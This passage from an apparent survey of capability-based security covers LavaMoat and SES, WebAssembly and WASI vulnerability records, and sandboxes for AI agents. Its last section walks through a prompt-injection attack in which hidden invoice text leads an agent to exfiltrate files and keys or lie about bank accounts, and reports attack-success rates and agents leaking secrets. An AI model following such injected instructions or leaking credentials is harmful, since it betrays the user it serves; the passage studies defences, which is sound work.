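LavaMoat protects only the application that uses it. If a website without LavaMoat loaded the malicious `chalk`, the protections inside MetaMask would not have helped, because the malware changed the payment request before MetaMask received it. The user's remaining defence was to check the recipient's address in the wallet. The attacker collected only about $1,000 in two days, even though few sites are likely to have used LavaMoat.

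Most npm malware attacks during installation, before any compartment exists. Among the malicious packages that Cornelissen and Balliu classified, 1,594 attacked during installation and 41 at runtime. npm lets packages run scripts as soon as a developer installs them. LavaMoat has a separate tool, `allow-scripts`, that blocks these scripts unless the developer has approved them. The LavaMoat project recommends this tool as the first step, though it uses an ordinary list of permissions and does not depend on capabilities.

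### MetaMask, Agoric and XS

MetaMask is the largest documented user of Hardened JavaScript. It relies on SES to confine plug-ins from other developers, called Snaps, and to protect its own code from malicious packages. MetaMask's developer, Consensys (2026), reports more than 100 million downloads in about 190 countries. Blockworks' *MetaMask monthly active users nears all-time high* reports over 30 million monthly users in January 2024, which is a better measure of actual use. Both figures include the mobile app, but Halltari and Obici's *Supply chain attacks* examined weaknesses in the browser extension, so LavaMoat may protect fewer people than these figures suggest. The figures also don't show how many people use Snaps.

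Agoric runs a platform for smart contracts, programs that control digital money according to fixed rules. It uses SES to separate contracts by different authors. XS, a JavaScript engine for embedded devices, has its own implementation of Hardened JavaScript. Both uses show that the design works outside browsers, but *SES* gives no numbers for either.

LavaMoat itself has a modest number of users. Socket's *@lavamoat/webpack* reports 21,721 weekly downloads of LavaMoat's plug-in for webpack, a tool that combines an application's code into files for the browser. Socket's *@lavamoat/allow-scripts* reports 104,396 for the script blocker. The number of projects using each package is much lower, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

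### Broken packages and slower starts

Freezing the built-in objects breaks some harmless code. JavaScript objects inherit methods such as `toString()` from a shared built-in object, and programmers sometimes give one object its own version by simple assignment. If the shared object is frozen, the assignment fails, even though it would have changed only the object that inherits from it. Programmers can avoid this by defining the method with a longer command. *SES* reports that most ordinary JavaScript runs without changes and that library authors are generally willing to make this fix.

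The Conffab talk *Hardened JavaScript* credits changeable built-ins with helping the language grow, because libraries can use them to add new features to older browsers. Under Hardened JavaScript, such a library must run before lockdown, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. LavaMoat's webpack plug-in also does not support some of webpack's features for loading code at runtime, according to its documentation.

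The closest performance measurements come from NodeShield, which checks packages in a similar way but gives each one a separate set of built-ins. On servers, it increased response times by at most 2% and memory use by 43% to 251%. Short-running programs slowed down the most because NodeShield does most of its work at startup. A brief command in the web framework Sails took 1.37 seconds instead of 0.26. LavaMoat may need less memory because SES compartments share their built-ins, but it still has to set up hundreds of compartments for an application with hundreds of packages.

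### Audits and advisories

In June 2021, three outside engineers spent four weeks examining SES. They found no previously unknown vulnerabilities, and their work led to one code change. The following month, MetaMask led a joint bug hunt that found no critical flaws.

Two years later, Ricardo Vieitez Parra, a member of the SES community, found a way to escape a compartment. Kowal's *Disclosure of Hardened JavaScript shim (ses) vulnerability CVE-2023-39532* (2023) explains that confined code could use the host program's `import()` to load more code. On Node.js, the usual system for running JavaScript outside a browser, the loaded code had all the user's authority. OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. The developers privately warned the production users they knew of and published fixes for every affected version series.

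GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* lists less severe flaws from 2022 and 2025. The 2025 flaw let confined code read certain variables that a web page had declared outside any function, which could have exposed a wallet's key if the wallet stored it in such a variable. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025) records that version 1.12.0 fixed the problem.

Reviewers have found more to criticize in LavaMoat. In June 2024 Halltari and Obici described two weaknesses. The first was that LavaMoat altered a package's code after checking its syntax, which a malicious package could exploit to run outside its compartment. The second was in an optional safeguard that removes dangerous functions from the whole web page. A new frame comes with a fresh set of these functions, and the tool meant to catch new frames missed one way of creating them, so an attacker could get the functions back. A malicious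 package that combined both could have read the encrypted keys in MetaMask's storage. LavaMoat's developers released a fix for the compartment escape within two days, but the frame problem was harder to fix because browsers offer so many ways to create frames. OtterSec found further ways around the protections when it audited the webpack plug-in later that year.

As with Caja, these flaws were mostly in the code around the capability model. The clean audits of 2021 are therefore good evidence that SES was carefully engineered, but they provide little evidence about the security of a complete application, which also depends on LavaMoat and the browser. LavaMoat's developers are still maintaining it. Snyk's *lavamoat* page shows regular releases of the Node.js version up to June 2026 and no known vulnerabilities in recent ones.

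### The standard and the money

Hardened JavaScript is a proposal to TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, and LavaMoat's documentation describes it as "standards-track". Until browsers build it in, applications have to add it with SES. A browser could probably control features such as `import()` more reliably than a library can. The project's website, Hardened JavaScript, notes that the XS and SES implementations have not yet converged, so code written for one may need changes for the other.

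The best-known users, MetaMask and Agoric, both handle cryptocurrency. A thief who obtains a wallet's key can transfer the money at once, and usually no bank can reverse the payment. The malware in the Copay attack targeted the keys of users with large enough balances. A wallet company therefore has a strong reason to accept broken packages and regular policy reviews, whereas the developer of an ordinary website may never suffer the consequences of a compromised package.

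The concentration also reflects who built the tools. MetaMask developed LavaMoat with funding from Consensys, and Agoric runs the bug bounty that covers SES. These companies had experts who could fix an incompatible package or correct a policy, much as seL4's early users relied on the kernel's creators. Other companies with a lot to lose, such as banks, would first have to hire or train such experts.

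## Vulnerability records: WebAssembly and its system interface

Programmers can compile C, Rust and other languages to WebAssembly, a portable code format that a runtime executes in a browser, on a server or inside another application. WebAssembly can therefore confine code from many languages, while Hardened JavaScript confines only JavaScript. Outside browsers, WebAssembly code often gets access to files, clocks and network connections through the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), which relies largely on capabilities. The Bytecode Alliance, an industry group, maintains Wasmtime, a widely used runtime. In 2026 it began using language models to search Wasmtime for flaws, and the yearly count of published vulnerabilities in the group's products rose about tenfold.

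### Isolated memory and granted access

WebAssembly isolates a unit of code, called a module, from everything around it. Each module has a linear memory, a block of bytes addressed from zero, and cannot name an address outside that block. According to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026), a module can also jump only to checked locations and call only the outside functions that the host, the program containing the runtime, has given it. A module with no such functions can calculate but cannot open a file or find out the time.

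The runtime's compiler builds these limits into the machine code it produces. In ordinary WebAssembly, an address is the sum of two 32-bit numbers, so it never needs more than 33 bits. By default, Wasmtime leaves a large empty range of addresses after the module's memory, and any access to that range causes a fault. This protection works only if the compiler calculates addresses correctly. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* lists a 2023 flaw in which the compiler could produce 35-bit addresses, enough to reach past the empty range.

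Unlike CHERI, WebAssembly does not check the bounds of each object, so a C program that overflows a buffer can still corrupt its own data, though not the host's.

WASI, a standard set of functions that a host can supply, determines what a module can reach. Some of these functions work only on resources the host has already granted. A host can also leave WASI out and supply its own functions, as browsers do.

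### Reading one file

Suppose a company runs modules that its customers have uploaded, and one of them needs to read a log file. The read works like this:

1. Before the module starts, the host opens the directory `/srv/customer7/logs` and grants it to the module as `logs`, with permission to read but not to write.
2. The runtime enters the directory in a table it keeps for the module. The module receives a handle, such as 3.
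3. The module asks to open `june/errors.txt` beneath handle 3.
4. The runtime looks up the handle, checks the permissions and follows the path. It refuses any path that leads out of the directory, whether through `..` or through a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path.
5. If the file exists, the module gets a second handle, such as 4, and reads the contents through it.

WASI has no function that opens a path from the root of the host's file system. C programs can still call `open()` with an ordinary path because WASI's C library finds the granted directory that matches the path, as libpreopen did in the FreeBSD experiments.

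### From CloudABI to components

This design comes from CloudABI, which Ed Schouten created in 2015 as a variant of POSIX built on Capsicum's ideas. A CloudABI program ran in capability mode from its first instruction and received all its initial descriptors from whoever started it. Few people adopted CloudABI, and its development stopped. The first version of WASI, in 2019, adopted many of CloudABI's functions and its separate rights for each descriptor. WASI was easier to adopt because programmers who wanted WebAssembly had to recompile their software anyway.

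The release dates and status of the later versions come from WASI.dev's *Releases* and WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3*.

| Version | Released | Runs | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2019 | Modules | Legacy, but more runtimes support it than 0.2 |
| 0.2 | January 2024 | Components | Stable, superseded by 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 11 June 2026 | Components | Current |

In WebAssembly's Component Model, a component packages one or more modules with a typed description of the functions it imports and exports. Two components in the same program share no memory, so if one sends the other a string, the runtime copies it. A component refers to a resource, such as an open file, by a handle in its own table. It can lend the handle to another component for the length of a call or transfer it permanently.

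Version 0.3 added streams and futures, which carry data that arrives over time. According to the Bytecode Alliance, a component can give these away but cannot lend them. In version 0.2, a component waiting for data could not pass the host's wake-up signal on to its caller, so components that waited for data were hard to combine.

A world lists everything a component may import and export. In version 0.3, the world for web services includes an HTTP client, clocks and random numbers, but no files. The world for command-line programs includes files and network sockets. An operator can therefore tell from a component's world that the component cannot read files, much as a Fuchsia manifest shows which services a program can use.

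Worlds are a coarse way to grant authority, however. In version 0.2, a component needed a network handle before it could connect. Version 0.3 removed the handle, and the world now grants network access to the component as a whole, which is ambient authority on a small scale. A component with sockets can name any address, and the host has to check each one against the host's rules. The loss is modest, since a 0.2 component could usually get the network handle with a single call, but a component can no longer delegate network access by passing on the handle.

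Standard libraries can cause a related problem by forcing a component to import files and sockets that its own code never uses. The Bytecode Alliance plans to let components mark such imports as optional.

### Language support and the route to version 1.0

WASI.dev's *Languages* shows that support for WASI varies widely between programming languages. Rust supports all three versions, although its 0.3 support comes from a separate library. C, C++ and Python can produce components for 0.2. The official Go compiler and Zig still produce only modules for 0.1, and support for Java and Swift is only planned. Most programmers therefore can't yet use the current version in their usual language.

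WASI 1.0 will have to wait for Component Model 1.0, which requires native support in at least two browser engines. Mozilla has presented an experiment in which WebAssembly code that made many changes to a web page ran almost twice as fast when it called the browser directly instead of through JavaScript. Chrome's developers have opened an issue to evaluate the idea, but neither browser maker has committed to it. Meanwhile, a tool called jco converts components into ordinary WebAssembly and JavaScript, and marks the code it generates so that browser makers can count how often people use components.

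Calls between components also need to be faster. One of Wasmtime's developers found that the support for asynchronous calls made even plain calls between components take about 3.5 times as long. The developers plan to remove most of this overhead. Until they do, it discourages programmers from dividing software into many small components, as slow calls did on Hydra.

### Who uses WASI

Fastly's Compute platform uses Wasmtime to run customers' code. This is a demanding use because the customers are strangers to one another. Microsoft's Wassette runs tools for AI agents as components. The Bytecode Alliance describes both WASI and the Component Model as heavily used in production, and WASI.dev says the same of WASI 0.1, but neither gives usage figures.

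WebAssembly's popularity is a poor substitute for these figures. All the major browsers run it, which puts it on billions of devices, but browsers do not include WASI. Outside browsers, some hosts supply only their own functions. One such interface is proxy-wasm, for network proxy plug-ins, which is still at the earliest stage of becoming part of WASI. Bare WebAssembly therefore has far more users than WASI. Within WASI, the oldest version is the best established, and it has directory handles but none of the typed resources or worlds that came later.

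### The search of April 2026

On 9 April 2026 the Bytecode Alliance published 12 security advisories for Wasmtime, three times as many as in all of 2025. According to the Alliance's account, *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), its own team found 11 of them with language models during a three-week search. Several AI agents looked for flaws in the code, then tried to confirm each suspected flaw by building a working demonstration. Most of the results came in the first week, and nothing new turned up after the second.

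Two of the flaws were critical, as many as the project had ever published before. Both could have let a module access memory outside its own, but neither affected the default settings. One was in Winch, a newer compiler that users have to select. The other was in Cranelift, the default compiler, and affected only 64-bit Arm processors. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that a default protection against another kind of attack also blocked attacks through the Cranelift flaw.

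Researchers had formally verified the rules by which Cranelift chooses machine instructions, but nobody had updated the mathematical model to match version 32, which introduced the flaw. When the team updated the model, the verification detected the flaw immediately. seL4's developers update their proofs as the kernel's code changes, and Wasmtime's maintainers now want to check every change to Cranelift's rules automatically.

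### Flaws by layer

Ten of the 11 flaws found in the search were in two layers. The eleventh was in the code that reuses memory and could have exposed one module's data to the next. The table adds examples from later in the year.

| Layer | Found in the April search | Later in 2026 | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 6 | Critical flaws in October and December | At worst, control of the host program |
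| Component boundary | 4 | Many ways to crash the host, and one possible escape | Usually a crash |
| Path handling | 0 | Flaws in May, July, August and October | Access to files beyond the grant |

The compiler flaws are the most dangerous. In October the maintainers fixed two in Cranelift that they rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, one of which affected every type of processor. They fixed another, rated 9.8, on 4 December, according to OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026). An attacker can use either October flaw only if a host compiles a module the attacker has chosen, as Fastly's platform does for its customers. The maintainers had not reported any attacks when The Hacker News described the October flaws.

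These flaws matter to WASI, although none involves a mistake in how it grants access, because its handles are safe only while the module stays inside its memory. A module that escapes can bypass the table of handles and may be able to use whatever ambient authority the host program has. The compiler is therefore a large part of the trusted computing base. CHERI avoids this dependence by checking pointers in the processor. An operator can limit the damage from an escape by also confining the host, for example with seccomp or Landlock.

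Of the four April flaws at the component boundary, three were in the code that copies strings between components, and one was in the conversion of another data type. The developers had written individual tests with both valid and invalid strings, but their fuzzing, which feeds code large numbers of generated inputs, checked only valid strings. A malicious component can send invalid ones. The flaws were mistakes in handling data and did not let a component forge a handle. However, the Component Model creates the opportunity for such mistakes by requiring the runtime to translate values between components that may be hostile. One planned change would move some of the string conversion from the runtime into the components.

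### Why path handling kept failing

The April search found nothing wrong with path handling, but the team had concentrated on the compilers and the core of the runtime. In May a flaw rated High let modules bypass some read-only grants. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) gave users a day's notice of the fix. Wasmtime's own command-line program was unaffected because, as GitLab explains, it always grants full permissions on files and so had no read-only grants to bypass.

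In July the maintainers fixed a similar flaw. When a module renamed a file or created a second name for it, the runtime checked the permissions on the directories but not on the files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026) describes how a module with read-only access to a file could then overwrite it.

August's flaw was more serious. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates it 8.8 out of 10. A module with write access to any one granted directory could read and write every file the host could. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance* attributes the flaw to a library's handling of certain symbolic links. The flaw affected macOS and older Linux kernels that lack `openat2()`, the call that lets the kernel keep a path inside a directory. A related flaw affecting macOS and FreeBSD followed in October.

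All four flaws can fairly be called implementation errors, since WASI's design never allowed the access that modules gained. But the design makes such errors likely, because a module names a file by a directory handle plus a string, and the runtime has to predict how each operating system will interpret that string. GitLab's *CVE-2024-38358* (2024) records a similar mistake in Wasmer, a separate runtime, which let modules follow a symbolic link out of a granted directory. The August flaw supports Capsicum's choice to check paths inside the kernel.

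The rules for network addresses have failed in the same way. One of the flaws published in October could let a module reach a forbidden server through a permitted one, which makes the permitted server a confused deputy.

### What the rising count measures

stack.watch counts 65 vulnerabilities in the Bytecode Alliance's products in 2026, up to 13 November. It counts 6 for 2025 and between 5 and 8 for each of the four years before that. The total includes a smaller runtime, WAMR, and most of the recent entries concern crashes or excessive use of memory, not escapes.

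The critical Cranelift flaw of April had been in the code since version 32, and the team needed only two weeks with the new tools to find it and ten others. The increase in reports therefore does not mean that Wasmtime became ten times less secure in a year. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher and that the hard part is deciding which reports are real. If so, earlier years had few reports mostly because people had searched little. New code also accounts for some of the increase. At least 14 of the October and November entries affect only Wasmtime 46 and later, and version 46 was the first to run WASI 0.3 by default.

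Operators have to keep up with frequent releases. One long-supported version line went from release 36.0.7 in April to 36.0.24 in early December. Support for another, version 24, ended in August, and it received no fix for October's critical flaws.

Comparing Wasmtime's total with another sandbox's would mislead unless people had searched both equally hard for flaws. Virtual machines, the usual alternative for running strangers' code, also have serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports one that worked in the live sandboxes of the hosting company Vercel, the same month that Wasmtime's maintainers fixed the two critical flaws in Cranelift.

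## Trials with AI agents: capability runtimes for tools and generated code

AI agents often read text from strangers and then run code that a language model has just written. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which text an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Since 2025 several groups have tried to limit the damage by running an agent's tools or generated code with capabilities. Their results are good for short programs that call a few tools, but coding agents, which need compilers and shells, still mostly run in ordinary sandboxes.

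### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose Maria asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a folder and email the summary to her accountant, Tom. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send an outside address all the invoices and any passwords or keys the agent can find.

Maria could give the agent a shell in a container that holds the invoices, her email and cloud storage credentials, and a connection to the internet. The attack then goes as follows:

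1. The agent reads the invoices, and the hidden instruction reaches the model along with the rest of the text.
2. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and writes a command that packs up the files and keys and uploads them.
3. The shell runs the command. The container doesn't stop it, because the command uses only files and a connection that the container provides.

The container still protects everything Maria left outside it. But the agent has become the attacker's confused deputy.

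Alternatively, Maria's software could run the agent's code in an interpreter that gives it just a read-only view of the folder and one function, `mail_tom(text)`. The function runs outside the interpreter, where it adds Tom's address and Maria's credentials. In the table, the model is assumed to follow the injected instruction in both cases.

| Injected instruction | Shell in a container | Folder and `mail_tom` only |
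|---|---|---|
| Send the invoices to an outside address | Succeeds | Fails, because the function mails only Tom |
| Find keys and upload them | Succeeds | Fails, because the code has no keys and no network |
| Delete or change the invoices | Succeeds | Fails, because the folder is read-only |
| Send Tom 500 messages | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the function sets a limit |
| Leave one invoice out of the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds |
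| Tell Tom that a supplier has a new bank account | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row may be the most profitable for the attacker, since Tom could pay into the wrong account. The system could not detect this misuse, because Maria did allow the agent to write to Tom. If the function for emailing Tom accepted formatted email, the attacker could also have the agent include an image whose web address contained text from the other invoices, and Tom's email program might send that text to the attacker when it loaded the image. A function that accepts only plain text prevents this.

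### Exposing a tool without authorizing its use

A developer might also give the agent a general tool, `send_email(recipient, text)`, and rely on the model to fill in Tom's address. In capability terms, the agent then holds an unattenuated reference that lets it email anyone. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of popular software for building agents to see whether it guards against this. The audit covered LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe.

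All three let developers choose which tools an agent can see. By default, they check at most that the tool exists and that the values supplied by the model have the right form, not whether the call is allowed with those values. Stripe's toolkit can also use a key with restricted permissions, but within those permissions it passes on whatever amount or customer the model specifies. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain ran a call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's.

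*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of agents that pass work to other agents, reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph. Neither finding means the code is flawed, because a framework cannot come with a list of the accounts a shop trusts, and developers can add their own checks or ask a person to approve each call. The danger is that a developer may assume choosing the tools was enough.

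Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with limits the operator sets, such as a list of permitted accounts and a maximum payment, and refuses any call they do not cover. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, as well as 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reasons for each refusal and tried again. The prepared attempts had exposed a serious bug in an earlier version, which accepted the value "not a number" as a payment below the maximum.

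ScopeGate is a reference monitor, like CapScope. `mail_tom` gets the same result for one recipient by removing the value that needs checking. A list is more practical when an agent deals with hundreds of customers, but then the protection depends on comparing strings correctly.

### Cloudflare's bindings

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing and calling them. Normally the model requests one tool call at a time and reads each result before requesting the next. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* (2025) instead turns the tool descriptions into a programming interface and has the model write a program that uses it.

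Each program runs in a new isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine used in Chrome. The usual functions for contacting the internet fail, so the program can reach outside services only through bindings, objects that the surrounding application has put in the program's environment. A binding is a capability in the full sense. The application keeps the access keys and adds them to requests after the requests leave the isolate, so generated code cannot leak a key.

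The agent's code can still misuse the service behind the key. If Maria's developer supplied a binding for her whole email account, the hidden instruction could make the code send mail to anyone. To prevent this, the developer would have to write a narrower binding with Tom's address built in. In an example from Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, the agent's code gets a single binding for one chat room.

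A developer can also require a person's approval for particular calls. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains what happens when a program reaches such a call:

1. The system records the call and its values, then stops the program.
2. A person sees the proposed call and approves or rejects it.
3. After approval, the program runs again from the beginning. Earlier calls return their recorded results instead of taking effect twice.
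4. The approved call takes effect, and the program continues.

Maria could therefore read the message before Tom received it, but she would notice a false bank account only if she compared it with the supplier's earlier invoices.

Cloudflare says that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds, about 100 times faster than a typical container. Its *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026), which announced in March that the service was open to all paying customers, adds that generated programs can cut the cost of running the model by up to 80%. These figures come from the company selling the service, and the saving would be largest for tasks with many tool calls. Even so, the speed and savings are an important difference from earlier capability systems, which mostly offered protection but ran slower or took more effort to use. Developers may adopt Code Mode because it is cheaper and get the bindings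 as well. The software was still experimental in June 2026.

### Wassette and Monty

Microsoft's Wassette runs individual tools as WebAssembly components on Wasmtime and offers them to any agent that supports MCP. A tool starts without access to files or the network. In Microsoft's demonstration, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot installs a component that fetches web pages, and the user then has to grant the component access to the one website it needs. The agent sometimes needs a reminder to fix permission errors.

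Wassette confines the tools it runs, but not the agent's other tools. Microsoft switched off Copilot's built-in tools for web access before the demonstration so that Copilot would use the confined one. If Maria's agent kept its ordinary shell, whoever wrote the hidden instruction could tell the agent to use the shell instead. Permission to access a website is also broader than `mail_tom`, because an email provider's website will accept a message to any address. Microsoft published no measurements with the announcement.

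Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is an interpreter for a subset of Python. Its two main ways of granting access match the invoice example. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, the surrounding application can make a real folder available as read-only and can supply functions. When generated code calls a supplied function, Monty pauses the code, the application runs the function, and Monty resumes the code with the result. The application can also save the paused program and continue it later on another machine, which is useful when a person has to approve the call.

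Pydantic's *Monty* reports that starting a sandbox and running ten short commands takes 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 200 milliseconds for WebAssembly on Wasmtime and 900 for a Docker container. The test conditions favoured Monty, because its sandboxes came from a pool the application had already started, and the others had to repeat earlier commands each time. But even with a much smaller advantage, an application could use a new sandbox for every piece of generated code.

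In May, Willison had the coding agent Claude Code examine Monty (*pydantic-monty investigation*, 2026). Monty's time and memory limits appeared to work, and unsupported features generally caused clean errors. The investigation checked documented behaviour, so it is weaker evidence than an attack trial. Pydantic itself describes Monty as experimental and "not ready for prime time".

### CaMeL: planning before reading

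In all these runtimes, the model that reads the invoice also decides what to do next. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the two jobs. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL uses one model to plan and another to process untrusted data. Maria's request would go through these steps:

1. The planning model reads her request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the invoices. It writes a Python program that reads each file, obtains a summary and emails Tom.
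2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. When it needs a summary, it passes the invoice to the second model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter records where every value came from. Before it sends the email, it can check a policy, such as whether Tom may see data from this folder.

The hidden instruction can distort the summary, but it cannot add a second email or change the recipient, even if the program has a general email tool. It can also influence which part of the program runs. For example, if the plan includes a separate urgent message for overdue invoices, a false date could trigger that message.

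CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels on data that record where the data came from and who may read it, not references that a program uses to reach a resource. CaMeL therefore has more in common with systems that track information flow than with KeyKOS or E.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four areas and 35 attacker goals. The attackers place their instructions in emails, web pages and other data. Odersky and colleagues compared CaMeL's published results with those of their own system, TACIT, using the same two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. The percentages are the share of tasks completed.

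| Area | CaMeL, Gemini | TACIT, Gemini | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack messages | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |
| Successful attacks | 0 of 963 | 0 of 963 | 1 of 963 | 1 of 963 |

Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates comparable. That is generous to TACIT in the o4-mini trials, where TACIT completed fewer tasks in every area and trailed by more than 28 percentage points in office work. The security results are almost identical. In TACIT's one failure, the agent booked the correct hotel but quoted a planted review recommending another. This is the same kind of problem as a false summary for Tom.

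### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In their test, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then directed a notification agent to send Julie a summary. The database contained an instruction to email the data to somebody else. CaMeL kept this instruction away from the planning models of the first two agents. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the request as trusted instructions and added the extra email.

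The team's solution, multi-CaMeL, separates the instructions in each request from the data. Only the instructions go to the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter refuses any request whose instructions contain anything that came from a tool.

The team then divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The table gives the share that succeeded.

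| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without CaMeL, but those attacks were not designed for GPT-5.5, so the result is weak evidence that better models make such systems unnecessary. In a large trial cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attackers who could adapt their methods had some success against every leading model. A model's resistance has to be tested again for each new attack, while CaMeL's rule about who sees the data holds however persuasive the injected text is.

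That assurance reduced the number of tasks the agents could complete. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL increased it by less than one point. Agents completed fewer tasks partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If an invoice referred to a credit note in another folder, an ordinary agent could look for it, but CaMeL's program would do so only if the planning model had included that step.

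### TACIT: checking the program before it runs

Capabilities limit which tools an agent can use, but two permitted tools can still leak data when used together. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project leaks it. The team observed this leak with Claude 4.5 Haiku, with no attacker involved.

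TACIT, the Scala system from Odersky and colleagues, addresses such leaks by tracking capabilities in a program's types. A type normally records whether a value is a number, text or something else, and in TACIT it also records which capabilities the value can use. The compiler can therefore check that a function has no access to files or the network, and reject a program that uses a capability where none is allowed. *LACUNA* relies on the same feature of Scala.

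Suppose Maria's developer marks the invoice folder as classified:

1. The agent's program asks for access to the folder and reads the invoices. It receives each text in a sealed wrapper.
2. The program may process the text inside the wrapper, but only with functions that hold no capabilities. If such a function tries to write to a file or contact a server, the compiler rejects the whole program before it runs.
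3. To get a summary, the program passes the wrapped text to a second model that Maria trusts, perhaps one on her own computer. The summary comes back wrapped.
4. The program gives the wrapped summary to a mail function that the developer has written to accept classified text and send it to Tom.

If the program prints the summary, Maria sees the text but the agent's main model receives only asterisks, so the hidden instruction never reaches it. The trusted model does receive the instruction, so it could still produce a false summary. Access to the folder ends when the block of code that requested it finishes, and the compiler rejects code that tries to keep the capability for later. This limits the duration of access without requiring the go-between that revocation usually needs.

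Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would reveal secrets in a software project. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 malicious requests from users. With wrapped secrets, neither of the two models leaked anything in 131 trials. Without the wrappers, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. Sonnet resisted all the injections but leaked secrets to users who posed as people with a right to the information.

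The team built this benchmark around the property that TACIT guarantees, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the implementation worked. The guarantee also depends on an experimental part of the Scala compiler. Researchers have computer-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but not yet for the restricted language that agents use. TACIT also shares Joe-E's problem with libraries, because a programmer can mark a library as safe and the compiler will accept the claim.

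### The case for ordinary sandboxes

Much of a coding agent's work is running existing programs, such as compilers, package managers and test suites, which do not use bindings or Scala types. TACIT can restrict which commands an agent starts, but it does not check what those commands do once they are running. One command that Odersky and colleagues suggest allowing is sbt, a build tool that runs code from the project's own files. An agent that can edit those files could make sbt do almost anything the user can.

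Operating-system sandboxes confine such programs without changing them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervising process for checks the kernel cannot make, such as whether a program may connect to a particular server, and it needs no administrator rights. On the authors' computer, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command and did not slow the Redis database. Python, Node.js, the build tool make and the test runner pytest all worked unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng did not test a wider range of tools, and their ten security checks only confirmed that the rules worked as intended.

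Sandlock can also handle the invoices. Maria could give the agent's commands read access to the folder, block their network access, and pipe their output to a small trusted program that mails whatever it receives to Tom. This is narrower than allowing connections to her email provider, because Sandlock's web rules can restrict the server and the path but not a recipient named inside the request. With the pipe, the hidden instruction could do no more than it could with `mail_tom`. The pipe is a file descriptor handed to the commands, just as the shell hands open files to `cat`. A developer can therefore follow the capability approach at the boundary of a sandbox and still run any Linux program inside it.

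This works best for tasks whose needs are known in advance. It would be awkward for an agent that uses 20 methods of an online service, each with different limits. Bindings are more precise in that case. Sandlock also leaves the whole Linux kernel in the trusted computing base. For code from people who may attack one another, Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. These start in roughly 100 milliseconds, by their estimate, and can run the same compilers and shells.

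The leading coding agents mostly rely on sandboxes. In 2026 Odersky and colleagues described both Claude Code and its open-source rival OpenCode as running generated code in a sandbox, and Adam and colleagues describe a sandbox from Anthropic that wraps a whole tool server. Many agents also ask the user before a risky action. Adam and colleagues object that a sandbox around the whole server applies one fixed policy to every task, and that users who see too many requests stop reading them. Coding agents can also often read an entire project, including any keys stored there, so they keep considerable ambient authority inside the sandbox.

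### Do agents remove the cost of porting?

Hydra, EROS and seL4 all lacked software, and developers who tried Capsicum had to restructure their existing programs. An agent writes new code for each task, so it has no existing program to restructure. If models can write code for a capability system as easily as for an ordinary one, this obstacle, which held back most earlier systems, might disappear.

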